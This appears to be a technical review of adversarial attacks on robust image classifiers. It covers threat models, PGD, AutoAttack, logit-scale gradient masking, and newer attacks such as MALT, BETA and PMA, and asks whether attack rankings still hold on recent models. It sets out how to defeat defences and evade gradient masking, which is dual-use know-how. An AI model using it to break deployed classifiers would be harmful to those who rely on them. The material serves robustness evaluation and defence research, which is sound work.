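# Testing adversarial attacks on recent robust models: do results from older defences still hold?

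## Adversarial attacks, robust models and the question of whether results carry over

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model answers wrongly. An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for such an alteration. Researchers use attacks to measure how robust a model is, and they rank attacks by how often each one fools a set of test models within the same limits. These rankings depend on which models are in the set. Much of what researchers know about attacks comes from undefended models, meaning those trained in the ordinary way, and from a handful of early defences. Recent robust models differ from these in size, training data and architecture, so an attack that ranked first on the old models may not rank first on the new ones.

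Most of the evidence concerns image classifiers, because a successful attack is easy to define there. The change to the image must be small by a stated measure, and the classifier must give the wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, contrasted this with language models, where someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful and the attacker may usually type anything. They added that even the image problem, which they call a toy problem, remains largely unsolved.

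### What the attacker may change

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horse and truck. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value, so it consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. In the most common test, an attacker starts with a picture that a classifier labels correctly, such as a horse, and may raise or lower each number by at most 8. A red value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit as ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. A person will usually still see a horse in the altered picture, but an undefended model will usually label it as something else.

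Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a set of photographs imperceptibly so that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all of them ostriches. Random noise is far less effective. In their experiments on handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it got every digit wrong after much fainter adversarial changes. The direction of the change matters more than its size, and an attack is a method for finding a direction that causes misclassification.

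To say how large a change is, researchers use a norm, a rule that turns the list of 3,072 differences into one number. The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed. The L1 norm adds up the absolute sizes of the changes, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squares. The L∞ norm (L-infinity) is the largest single change. The same perturbation can be tiny in one norm and enormous in another:

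| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers move by 8 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One number moves from 0 to 255 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can make a faint change to the whole picture but can't add a single bright dot, while an attacker with an L0 budget of 10 can add the dot but can't change the whole picture.

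The budgets are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, adopted 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes. These values are meant to ensure that no permitted change alters what the picture shows, but this holds only approximately. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack had altered within the 8/255 budget. They estimated from this small study that the original label no longer fitted in roughly 10% of cases, so a score of 100% is not a sensible target.

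A threat model specifies what the attacker may do, expressed here as a norm and a budget, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker may see the probabilities the model outputs, or only its final label, or nothing. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, noted that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones, but not the reverse. They acknowledged that Lp budgets match real threats poorly, but argued that a model which fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail a more realistic one.

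Attacks also differ in what they optimise. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and tries to make the model's loss L as large as possible within it. A minimum-distance attack takes the wrong answer as given and tries to reach it with the smallest change δ. For a classifier f and a picture x with correct label y, the two problems are

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \ \text{ such that } f(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

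Szegedy and colleagues worked with a minimum-distance problem in the L2 norm. One run gives a distance for each picture, so a tester can find the accuracy at any ε by counting the pictures whose distance is larger. However, the altered pictures lie right at the border between two classes, so a slight variation in the classifier is enough to undo the effect. For this reason, Croce and Hein (2020) left such an attack out of their tests of randomised classifiers in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

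### Projected gradient descent

The baseline among fixed-budget attacks is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard. Each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, α for the step size, and Π for the projection back into the permitted region.

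For the horse picture, the attack first moves every number to a random point within 8 of its original value. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, which is high when the model assigns "horse" a low probability. A backward pass gives the gradient, which indicates for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every number by α = 2 in that direction. The projection step then moves any number that is more than 8 from its original value back to that limit, and the attack repeats from the forward pass. A red value of 120 might start at 125, go to 127, then to 129, which the projection cuts to 128, and then back down to 126 if the sign of the gradient flips.

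Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps in training and twenty for their hardest test on CIFAR-10. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and testers count an attack's query budget in these pairs of passes. Using the gradient's sign suits the L∞ norm, which lets every input value change by the full allowance. For L2, the attack follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a related attack that predates PGD and takes a single step of size ε.

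PGD could get stuck on a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting it 100,000 times on each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

### Adversarial training

A good attack can also be part of a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples; Mądry and colleagues put the idea in general form as a min-max problem:

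$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights to classify the altered pictures correctly, and repeats with the next batch. Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst-case picture, although its assumptions do not strictly hold for real networks. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a normal one.

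The attack used in adversarial training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at the full budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of pictures that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. The network also has to be large, since small ones trained against PGD ended up predicting a single class for every picture. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Their CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on these after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models on RobustBench with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture and still found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both for L∞ budgets.

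### Why a weak attack flatters a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute it exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Testers instead report accuracy under a particular attack. If the attack fails on a picture, either no permitted change produces an adversarial example or the attack missed one that does. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a looser bound.

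In Mądry and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

The gap was far larger with other defences. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested a winning entry from a defence competition, which placed a denoising network in front of an ImageNet classifier. The defence kept 75% accuracy on adversarial images made for the classifier alone, but accuracy fell to 0% when they ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. For comparison, they attacked an adversarially trained network with a method that needs no gradients, and only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not this method.

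Comparing attacks on the same model under the same threat model is fair because each gives an upper bound on the same true robust accuracy. The attack that yields the lowest accuracy gives the closest estimate, but this comparison applies only to that model.

### Two things that "transfer" can mean

Researchers use the word "transfer" for two different matters, and results about one are easily taken for results about the other.

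Transferability usually means that a picture altered to fool one model also fools another. It matters mainly to black-box attackers, who craft examples on a surrogate model of their own. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples often transfer, even between networks that learned from different data. How often they do depends heavily on how alike the models are. Mądry and colleagues made seven-step PGD examples on several networks and tested them on their adversarially trained network, which scored 87.3% on clean pictures. Its accuracy was 86.0% on examples from an undefended network of the same design, 64.2% on examples from a second, independently trained copy of the robust network, and 50.0% on examples made on the tested network itself.

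The other meaning is whether an attack that beats another on one set of models also beats it on a newer set, when both attacks have full access to the model under attack. "Ranking stability" is a better name for this. It does not depend directly on transferability, because each adversarial example is tested only on the model it was made on. An attack may rank first on every model even if each of its examples fools only the model it was made on.

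Croce and Hein's tests on models from 2017 to 2020 give mixed evidence on whether attack results carry over. They report separate results for four attacks: two versions of PGD with different loss functions, a minimum-distance attack, and Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in their test at ε = 8/255, the four attacks rank in the same order, apart from one tie, with Square Attack last. That order changes on a less robust model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020. PGD with the standard cross-entropy loss left that model at 89.48% accuracy, Square Attack reduced it to 35.82%, and PGD with the other loss reduced it to 0%. The stable order among the ten robust models is encouraging, but nearly all of them were variations on the 2017 recipe.

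Croce and colleagues observed that new L∞ attacks were commonly tested on just two publicly available defences per dataset, and warned that some attacks might already be overfitted to them. Carlini and colleagues had similarly argued that researchers had tuned the settings of existing attacks on existing defences, so these attacks had a good chance of doing badly on a new one.

### From masked gradients to large robust models

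How far the old results carry over depends on how much the defences have changed. Many defences from 2017 and 2018 relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on it. Some inserted an operation with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and others ran so many computations in a row that the gradient vanished or exploded. The paper describes a way around each of these. For an operation without a derivative, the attacker runs the real operation on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Such adaptive attacks, built for the defence being tested,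 reduced six of the seven to between 0% and 9% accuracy, while adversarial training kept 47%.

That result set the direction of the field. Croce and Hein later lowered the 2017 network's robust accuracy from 47.04% to 44.04% with AutoAttack, an ensemble of the four attacks described above, so the conjecture about PGD was nearly right. In the same evaluation, several supposedly better defences lost 30 percentage points or more.

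Most progress since then has come from adversarial training with more data. A 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues, trained with additional data, reached 59.53% on CIFAR-10 under the same ensemble, and the leading entry in 2021 reached 66.58%. Synthetic images from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, raised the record above 70% in 2023. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74%. They also estimated that matching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, too many to be practical. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of the leaderboard reaches 75.28%. It uses a technique from *MeanSparse* (2024), which adds an operation before every activation function of an already adversarially trained network to block small variations around each feature's average value.

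On ImageNet the change has been greater. The one L∞ model that Croce and Hein tested there kept 27.6% accuracy under attack, while Bunzel lists a best figure of 62.12%. Both the architectures and the training have changed. Of the four robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), the older ResNet design had a fairly short training schedule, while the three newer designs, including a vision transformer, were trained for 300 passes over the data with stronger augmentation (heavier random distortion of the training images). In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) start their ImageNet training with networks that have already learned general visual features through DINOv3, a large-scale pretraining method, rather than with random weights. They then train these networks adversarially,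 adding 4 million synthetic images.

All of these models are still trained with methods derived from the min-max problem of 2017, which is a reason to expect that attacks developed on the early networks will carry over at least in part. But nearly everything else about them has changed. A tester who relies on the public leaderboard will miss the latest changes, because its newest model dated from 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it.

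## Why an attack's settings go out of date

The designer of a white-box attack has to choose which loss to maximise, how long each step should be, which wrong class to aim for, where to start and when to stop. Researchers usually make these choices by trial on the models they have, so settings that work on one generation of models can fail on the next. The failure is hard to notice because accuracy stays high whether the attack has stalled or the model is robust.

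### The loss function

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss. A classifier computes a score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Cross-entropy is −log p_y, where y is the correct class, and its gradient with respect to the picture x is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

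Following this gradient lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong ones. But when the model assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, the factors p_y − 1 and p_i all approach zero, and the computer can round them to exactly zero.

Suppose the logit for "horse" is 40 above that of its nearest rival. The exact probability of "horse" is then about 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A 32-bit number can't represent a value so close to 1, so the computer stores 1, and the factor p_y − 1 becomes exactly 0. This already happens at a gap of 17. The rival's factor is still 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but it too becomes 0 once the gap reaches between 88 and 104, depending on the hardware. The gradient is then all zeros, so PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign, doesn't change the picture.

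Dividing all of a model's logits by ten leaves every prediction unchanged, so their scale has no bearing on robustness. The scale can still weaken an attack, as Croce and Hein showed on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. At the original scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. An attack using cross-entropy left the model at 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on clean images, while AutoAttack reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to give PGD a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

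The problem also appears in recent tests. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked networks for reading marks on ballots and included a budget of 255/255. A budget that large can turn any image into any other, so accuracy should fall to 0%. On the ResNet-20 networks, all the multi-step attacks with cross-entropy left accuracy above 0%, and on one of these networks a version of PGD with momentum left it at 16%. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also treats rounding errors as a cause of overestimated robustness, and describes MIFPE, a loss that Yu and colleagues designed to limit them.

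Croce and Hein's remedy was the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. Multiplying every logit by a constant multiplies the numerator and the denominator alike, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither. Here are two versions of one three-class model that differ only in scale:

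| Logits for horse, deer, dog | Stored probability of "horse" | Factor p_y − 1 | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 4 | 1 | 0 | −0.714 |
| 6, 2, 0.4 | 0.978 | −0.022 | −0.714 |

The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model classifies the picture correctly, and turns positive when another class scores higher than the correct one. The formula needs at least three classes, so a tester can't apply it unchanged to a task with two.

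The choice of loss matters more on some models than on others. Croce and Hein ran the same attack with three losses on 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. Average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the logit margin (the largest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit) and 48.53% with DLR. On individual models, the logit margin was up to 21 percentage points weaker than DLR and at most 5 points stronger, so they preferred DLR.

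That order did not hold on newer ImageNet models. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, ran 100-step PGD with each loss on 29 of the top models on RobustBench. DLR was stronger than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, but cross-entropy was stronger on eight of the eleven ImageNet models, though by at most 0.75 points. A tester who chose DLR because of the CIFAR results would have used the weaker loss on most of the ImageNet models.

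### The step size

Long steps in PGD cover the permitted region quickly but jump over the best points, while short steps tend to end at the nearest maximum. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer gains little. The best fixed size also differs from model to model. They proposed Auto-PGD, which starts with long steps and shortens them when progress slows.

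For a budget of 8, Auto-PGD starts with a step of 16, long enough to carry any pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. It adds some momentum, so that each move consists of three quarters of the new step and one quarter of the previous move. With 100 steps in all, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

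1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint this means 16 or fewer out of 22.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles, in which the loss rises for several steps, drops back and rises again without reaching a new high. Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the best point found so far and continues from there. The search therefore starts broad and becomes more local.

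Auto-PGD places its checkpoints at fixed fractions of the total number of steps, so a 40-step run makes its first check after step 9. The user therefore still has to choose the number of steps in advance, although Auto-PGD removes the need to set the step size. *SDM* (2026), which proposes a newer attack, wrongly credits Auto-PGD with removing the need to set either.

On the same 43 models, Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, using three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. It lost mainly on defences with gradient masking, where the longest fixed step worked best. Its average gain over the version that was most often the strongest of the six was 0.84 points with cross-entropy and 1.94 with DLR, both smaller than the 5.47 points gained by changing the loss from cross-entropy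 to DLR.

The step-size rule matters even less on recent models. In Xie and colleagues' results with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD and ordinary PGD differ by at most about 0.4 points on each of the 29 models. The gradient-masked models on which the step size decided the outcome are mostly gone from the top of the leaderboard.

### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein did not expect any single attack to work on every model, so they combined four in AutoAttack, with all settings fixed in advance. AutoAttack counts a picture as broken if any of the four breaks it. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) gives the number of forward and backward passes each attack needs for a picture that withstands all four. The last column shows how far each attack fell behind the best of the four on its worst model in the 2020 tests.

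| Component | How it searches | Passes | Largest shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps towards any wrong class | 200 | 89 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Nine runs of 100 steps, each towards one wrong class | 1,800 | under 12 |
| FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), targeted | Nine runs of 100 steps for the smallest change that reaches a given class | 2,727 | 59 |
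| Square Attack | 5,000 random changes, using only the model's output scores | 5,000 | 70 |

Cross-entropy is included because it is the standard loss and did best on randomised defences. Targeted DLR handles badly scaled logits. FAB treats the boundary between two classes as linear and steps towards it. It uses the gradients of the logits themselves, so it can succeed where the gradient of a loss computed from those logits is close to zero. Square Attack is included for models whose gradients are useless.

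A 2020 model by Xiao and colleagues shows why Square Attack is included. FAB failed on every picture, so accuracy stayed at the clean 79.28%. The cross-entropy attack lowered accuracy to 39.99%, targeted DLR to 32.34% and Square Attack to 20.44%. The four attacks together lowered it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different pictures.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy was also lower than reported in all nine tests of randomised defences.

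Even then, the four components were far from equally useful on the models that were actually robust. On the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, targeted DLR alone came within 0.24 points of the whole ensemble, and usually within 0.03. The other three attacks were there in case a model masked its gradients. Six years later, some testers no longer run all four. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it posed no threat to the models under test. This is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained networks, but a tester who drops a component because it adds nothing on today's models won't find out when a new defence makes it necessary again.

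### The target class

An attack without a target may raise the loss in any way it can, and the highest loss need not belong to a wrong answer. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example that works even with perfect arithmetic. Take ten classes and two altered pictures, both within the budget. For picture A, the model assigns 11% to the correct class, 9% to one wrong class and 10% to each of the other eight. The label is still right. For picture B, it assigns 49% to the correct class and 51% to a wrong one. Cross-entropy is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attack that returns the point with the highest cross-entropy returns A and misses the adversarial example. (An attack that checks the label after every step might still come across B on the way.)

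Their own attack, BETA (Best Targeted Attack), searches for each wrong class separately. For a class j, it starts at a random permitted point and uses a standard optimiser to increase z_j − z_y, the logit of j minus the logit of the correct class y. After the last step, it keeps the result with the largest difference across all the wrong classes. They prove that the attack would find an adversarial example whenever one exists if each search found its true maximum, but gradient steps on a real network aren't guaranteed to find it.

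On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps per class left accuracy 0.03 to 0.17 points higher than AutoAttack did, so it was very slightly weaker but needed only a fraction of the computation. Targeted Auto-PGD with the same 30 steps matched or beat BETA on all nine. Most of the attacks' strength therefore seems to come from targeting every class in turn, and very little from the choice of optimiser.

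The same paper also suggests that a model resists the attack used in its training better than it resists others. Robey and colleagues trained small networks in several ways and tested each with ten-step BETA and with Auto-PGD. BETA was the stronger attack on three of the four networks trained with other methods, while Auto-PGD was stronger on all three networks trained with BETA. The differences are mostly between 0.2 and 1.6 points, and each result comes from a single network.

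In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the doctoral thesis that includes this work, Robey (2024) points out that BETA needs a lot of computation because it computes one candidate for every incorrect class and discards all but one. On CIFAR-10, that means nine searches, or 270 steps, per image. On ImageNet, it would mean 999 searches, or 29,970 steps.

To limit computation, AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The limit of nine reflects CIFAR-10, where each image has nine wrong classes and the rule leaves none out. On ImageNet it leaves out 990. In the 2020 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version of DLR beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 cases, once by more than 12 points, but those tests could not show whether the nine classes with the highest logits were the best ones to target.

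MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues, changes only this choice. A high logit means that a class has little ground to make up, but some logits also respond much more strongly to changes in the picture than others. MALT therefore estimates the distance to each class j as

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|},$$

the gap between the two logits divided by the rate at which the best possible change to the picture closes it. The classes with the smallest distances come first. In the following example the logit for the correct class is 8 and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.3:

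| Wrong class | Logit | Gap | Size of gradient difference | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Dog | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Truck | 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.20 |

Ranking the target classes by logit gives deer, dog, truck, and ranking them by distance gives the reverse order. If the model were exactly linear, only an attack targeting "truck" could succeed, so an attacker who could try only one target and chose it by logit would pick "deer" and fail. Melamed and colleagues prove that the distance rule is optimal for linear classifiers in the L2 norm. For the L∞ budgets in their experiments, the same reasoning would lead to using the L1 norm of the gradient difference.

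MALT computes the distance for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs targeted Auto-PGD with the DLR loss on the nearest nine. On the one model tested this way, computing the distance for all 1,000 ImageNet classes gave exactly the same accuracy. For two ImageNet images that AutoAttack had failed to break, the target classes that worked ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

Such pictures are rare. Measured accuracy was 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower with MALT than with AutoAttack across four robust CIFAR-100 models, and 0.02 to 0.06 points lower across five ImageNet models. On the 5,000 ImageNet test pictures, 0.06 points is three pictures. MALT also broke every picture that AutoAttack broke.

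The saving in time is much larger. MALT needs at most 1,900 passes per image, against 9,727 for AutoAttack, and ran about five times as fast on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 it was about 3.5 times as fast, because AutoAttack succeeds on more of those images with its first attacks and then skips the later ones.

MALT's ranking uses gradients at the original picture, so it works only if the model is almost linear within the budget. Melamed and colleagues checked this on two robust models by moving away from each test picture in 100 small steps. The gradient hardly changed in random directions and changed more in adversarial ones, but a linear approximation still matched the logits closely in their examples. They tested MALT only on leading robust models. On a defence with masked gradients, the distances MALT calculates could be meaningless, and it doesn't include Square Attack as a backup.

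### The probability margin

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) by Xie and colleagues goes back to the loss. It maximises the difference between two probabilities,

$$L_{\mathrm{pm}} = p_{\max} - p_y ,$$

where p_max is the probability of the likeliest wrong class. The difference from the older losses lies in how strongly each one pushes on each logit. For a model that currently gives the correct class 50%, its best rival 30% and a third class 20%, the pushes are as follows:

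| Loss | Correct class | Best rival | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Logit margin | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Probability margin | −0.40 | +0.36 | +0.04 |

Cross-entropy puts 40% of its upward push on the third class, which helps only if that class wins. The logit margin pushes up only the current rival, even if another class would be easier to reach. The probability margin puts 10% on the third class, and this share shrinks to zero as the rival's probability approaches that of the correct class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that pushes away from the correct class and one that pulls towards the rival.

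The probability margin's advantage grew with the number of classes. Using Auto-PGD, Xie and colleagues found that it beat the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin by 1.22 points on average on the ImageNet models, but mostly by around 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. This fits the mechanism, since ImageNet has 998 classes besides the correct one and its rival.

But the new loss lacks the invariance to logit scale that DLR was designed to provide. If the logits differ by 40, p_y rounds to 1 and p_max is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the gradient of the probability margin vanishes, as it does for cross-entropy. PMA should therefore do badly on the 2019 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Xie and colleagues took their test models from the top of the leaderboard, where this kind of masking is rare, so their results can't show how PMA would do on a model with very large logits.

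Their results show that fixing a single cause of attack failure may not be enough. PGD with MIFPE, the loss designed to counter rounding errors, came within about half a percentage point of AutoAttack on ten of the eleven ImageNet models. The other model, labelled "Mixing", blends the outputs of a robust classifier and a more accurate ordinary one. On that model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 58.31%, while MIFPE left it at 62.53% and cross-entropy at 67.55%.

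### The starting point and the number of steps

PMA uses its first 25 steps to find a better starting point than PGD's random one. In these steps it optimises only one term of the loss, either raising p_max or lowering p_y. It then maximises the difference between the two for the remaining 75 steps. In both stages the step size starts at twice the budget and falls to zero along a cosine curve. Xie and colleagues took this schedule from an earlier attack, Margin Decomposition, which used logits instead of probabilities.

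With the same loss and 100 steps, the two-stage version lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than ordinary PGD on each of the 29 models. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the better start from that of the shrinking steps. With this loss, Auto-PGD lowered accuracy by at most 0.27 points more than ordinary PGD on any of these models.

Restarting from more random points can be a substitute, but it takes a lot of compute. In the one case where AutoAttack did not improve on a published figure in 2020, Qin and colleagues had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Those 36,000 steps gave a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%.

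More steps don't make up for an unsuitable loss either. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. The network was trained against a single-step attack, a form of adversarial training that takes little compute. The gap of almost nine points shows that a long run of PGD can still overstate the robustness of a model from 2025.

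Reducing the number of steps weakens an attack less when the rest of the attack is strong. In Robey and colleagues' tests, targeted Auto-PGD with 30 steps came within 0.15 points of the full AutoAttack on all nine models. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* cut the steps from 100 to 40 and left out FAB, and measured accuracies about half a point above those on RobustBench. It argues that most of the vulnerable images are misclassified early, that extra steps have little effect on the rest, and that comparisons between its models remain valid because all of them faced the same attack. But the comparisons are valid only if the shortened attack overestimates every model's accuracy by about the same amount, and half a point is several times the difference between some neighbours on the leaderboard.

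### How much the newer attacks gain

The table below compares the gains. A negative number means the attack found more adversarial examples than the one it replaced.

| Change of attack | Test models | Change in measured accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack for the original papers' own tests | 49 models up to 2020 | −64.25 to +0.03 |
| BETA for AutoAttack | 9 on CIFAR-10 | +0.03 to +0.17 |
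| MALT for AutoAttack | 9 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | −0.07 to 0 |
| PMA for AutoAttack | 29 on all three datasets | −0.03 to +0.37 |
| PMA plus targeted Auto-PGD for AutoAttack | the same 29 | −0.15 to −0.02 |

If a newer attack lowers a model's robust accuracy by ten points or more, the old attack was not working on that model, usually because of masked gradients, and the published claim of robustness no longer holds. A drop of a tenth of a point means that the old attack missed one picture in a thousand. For most recent models, the newer attacks lead to the same conclusions in less time. PMA takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time, and PMA combined with targeted Auto-PGD takes about 25%. Running time depends on hardware and code, so it is better to compare attacks using a fixed number of forward and backward passes, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) does.

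Differences in set-up can easily be larger than a gain of 0.06 points. For what appears to be the same robust ImageNet classifier, a Swin-L vision transformer, Melamed and colleagues measured 59.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Xie and colleagues measured 57.26%. The clean accuracies differ too, so at least part of the gap comes from something other than the attack. Such a small gain is meaningful only if both attacks ran on the same images with the same code.

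Small gains over AutoAttack also don't show how close its estimate is to the true robust accuracy. MALT, PMA and BETA all follow gradients from a point near the original picture, and MALT runs Auto-PGD itself, as AutoAttack does, so they could all miss the same adversarial examples. Xie and colleagues partly tested this by running 17 attacks on each of ten CIFAR-10 models and counting a picture as broken if any of them succeeded. For nine of the models, the resulting robust accuracy was 0.07 to 0.18 points below AutoAttack's.

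The tenth, the CIFAR-10 version of the "Mixing" model, lost 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%. It fell from third of the ten under AutoAttack to fifth under the 17 attacks.

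## Choosing the models to tune on and the models to test on

The designer of an attack uses models first to choose the loss, step size and other settings, and then to measure how strong the finished attack is. If the same models are used for both, part of the measured strength comes from fitting the settings to those models. A model zoo is a collection of trained models in one format, so running an attack on thirty of them takes little more work than running it on two, and the designer can reserve some for the final test. How informative that test is depends on which models the zoo contains.

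### What each kind of model can show

An undefended model is mainly useful for finding bugs in an attack. RobustBench lists a normally trained CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 0.00% at ε = 8/255, so an attack that leaves such a network with 5% accuracy has a fault in its code or settings. Undefended models can't show which of two working fixed-budget attacks is better, because both bring accuracy to zero. They are more useful for comparing minimum-distance attacks, which can still differ in how small a change they find.

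Testing an attack on a defence with masked gradients shows whether the attack needs informative gradients to work. On the 2020 model by Xiao and colleagues, for example, Square Attack was the strongest attack in AutoAttack, although it ranks last on ordinary adversarially trained models.

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof, for some test pictures, that no change within the budget alters the label. If an attack appears to succeed on one of those pictures, it has almost certainly exceeded the budget, perhaps because the projection step is missing or uses the wrong norm. The share of pictures with a proof is also a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues left lower bounds out of RobustBench because these bounds are often far below the true value.

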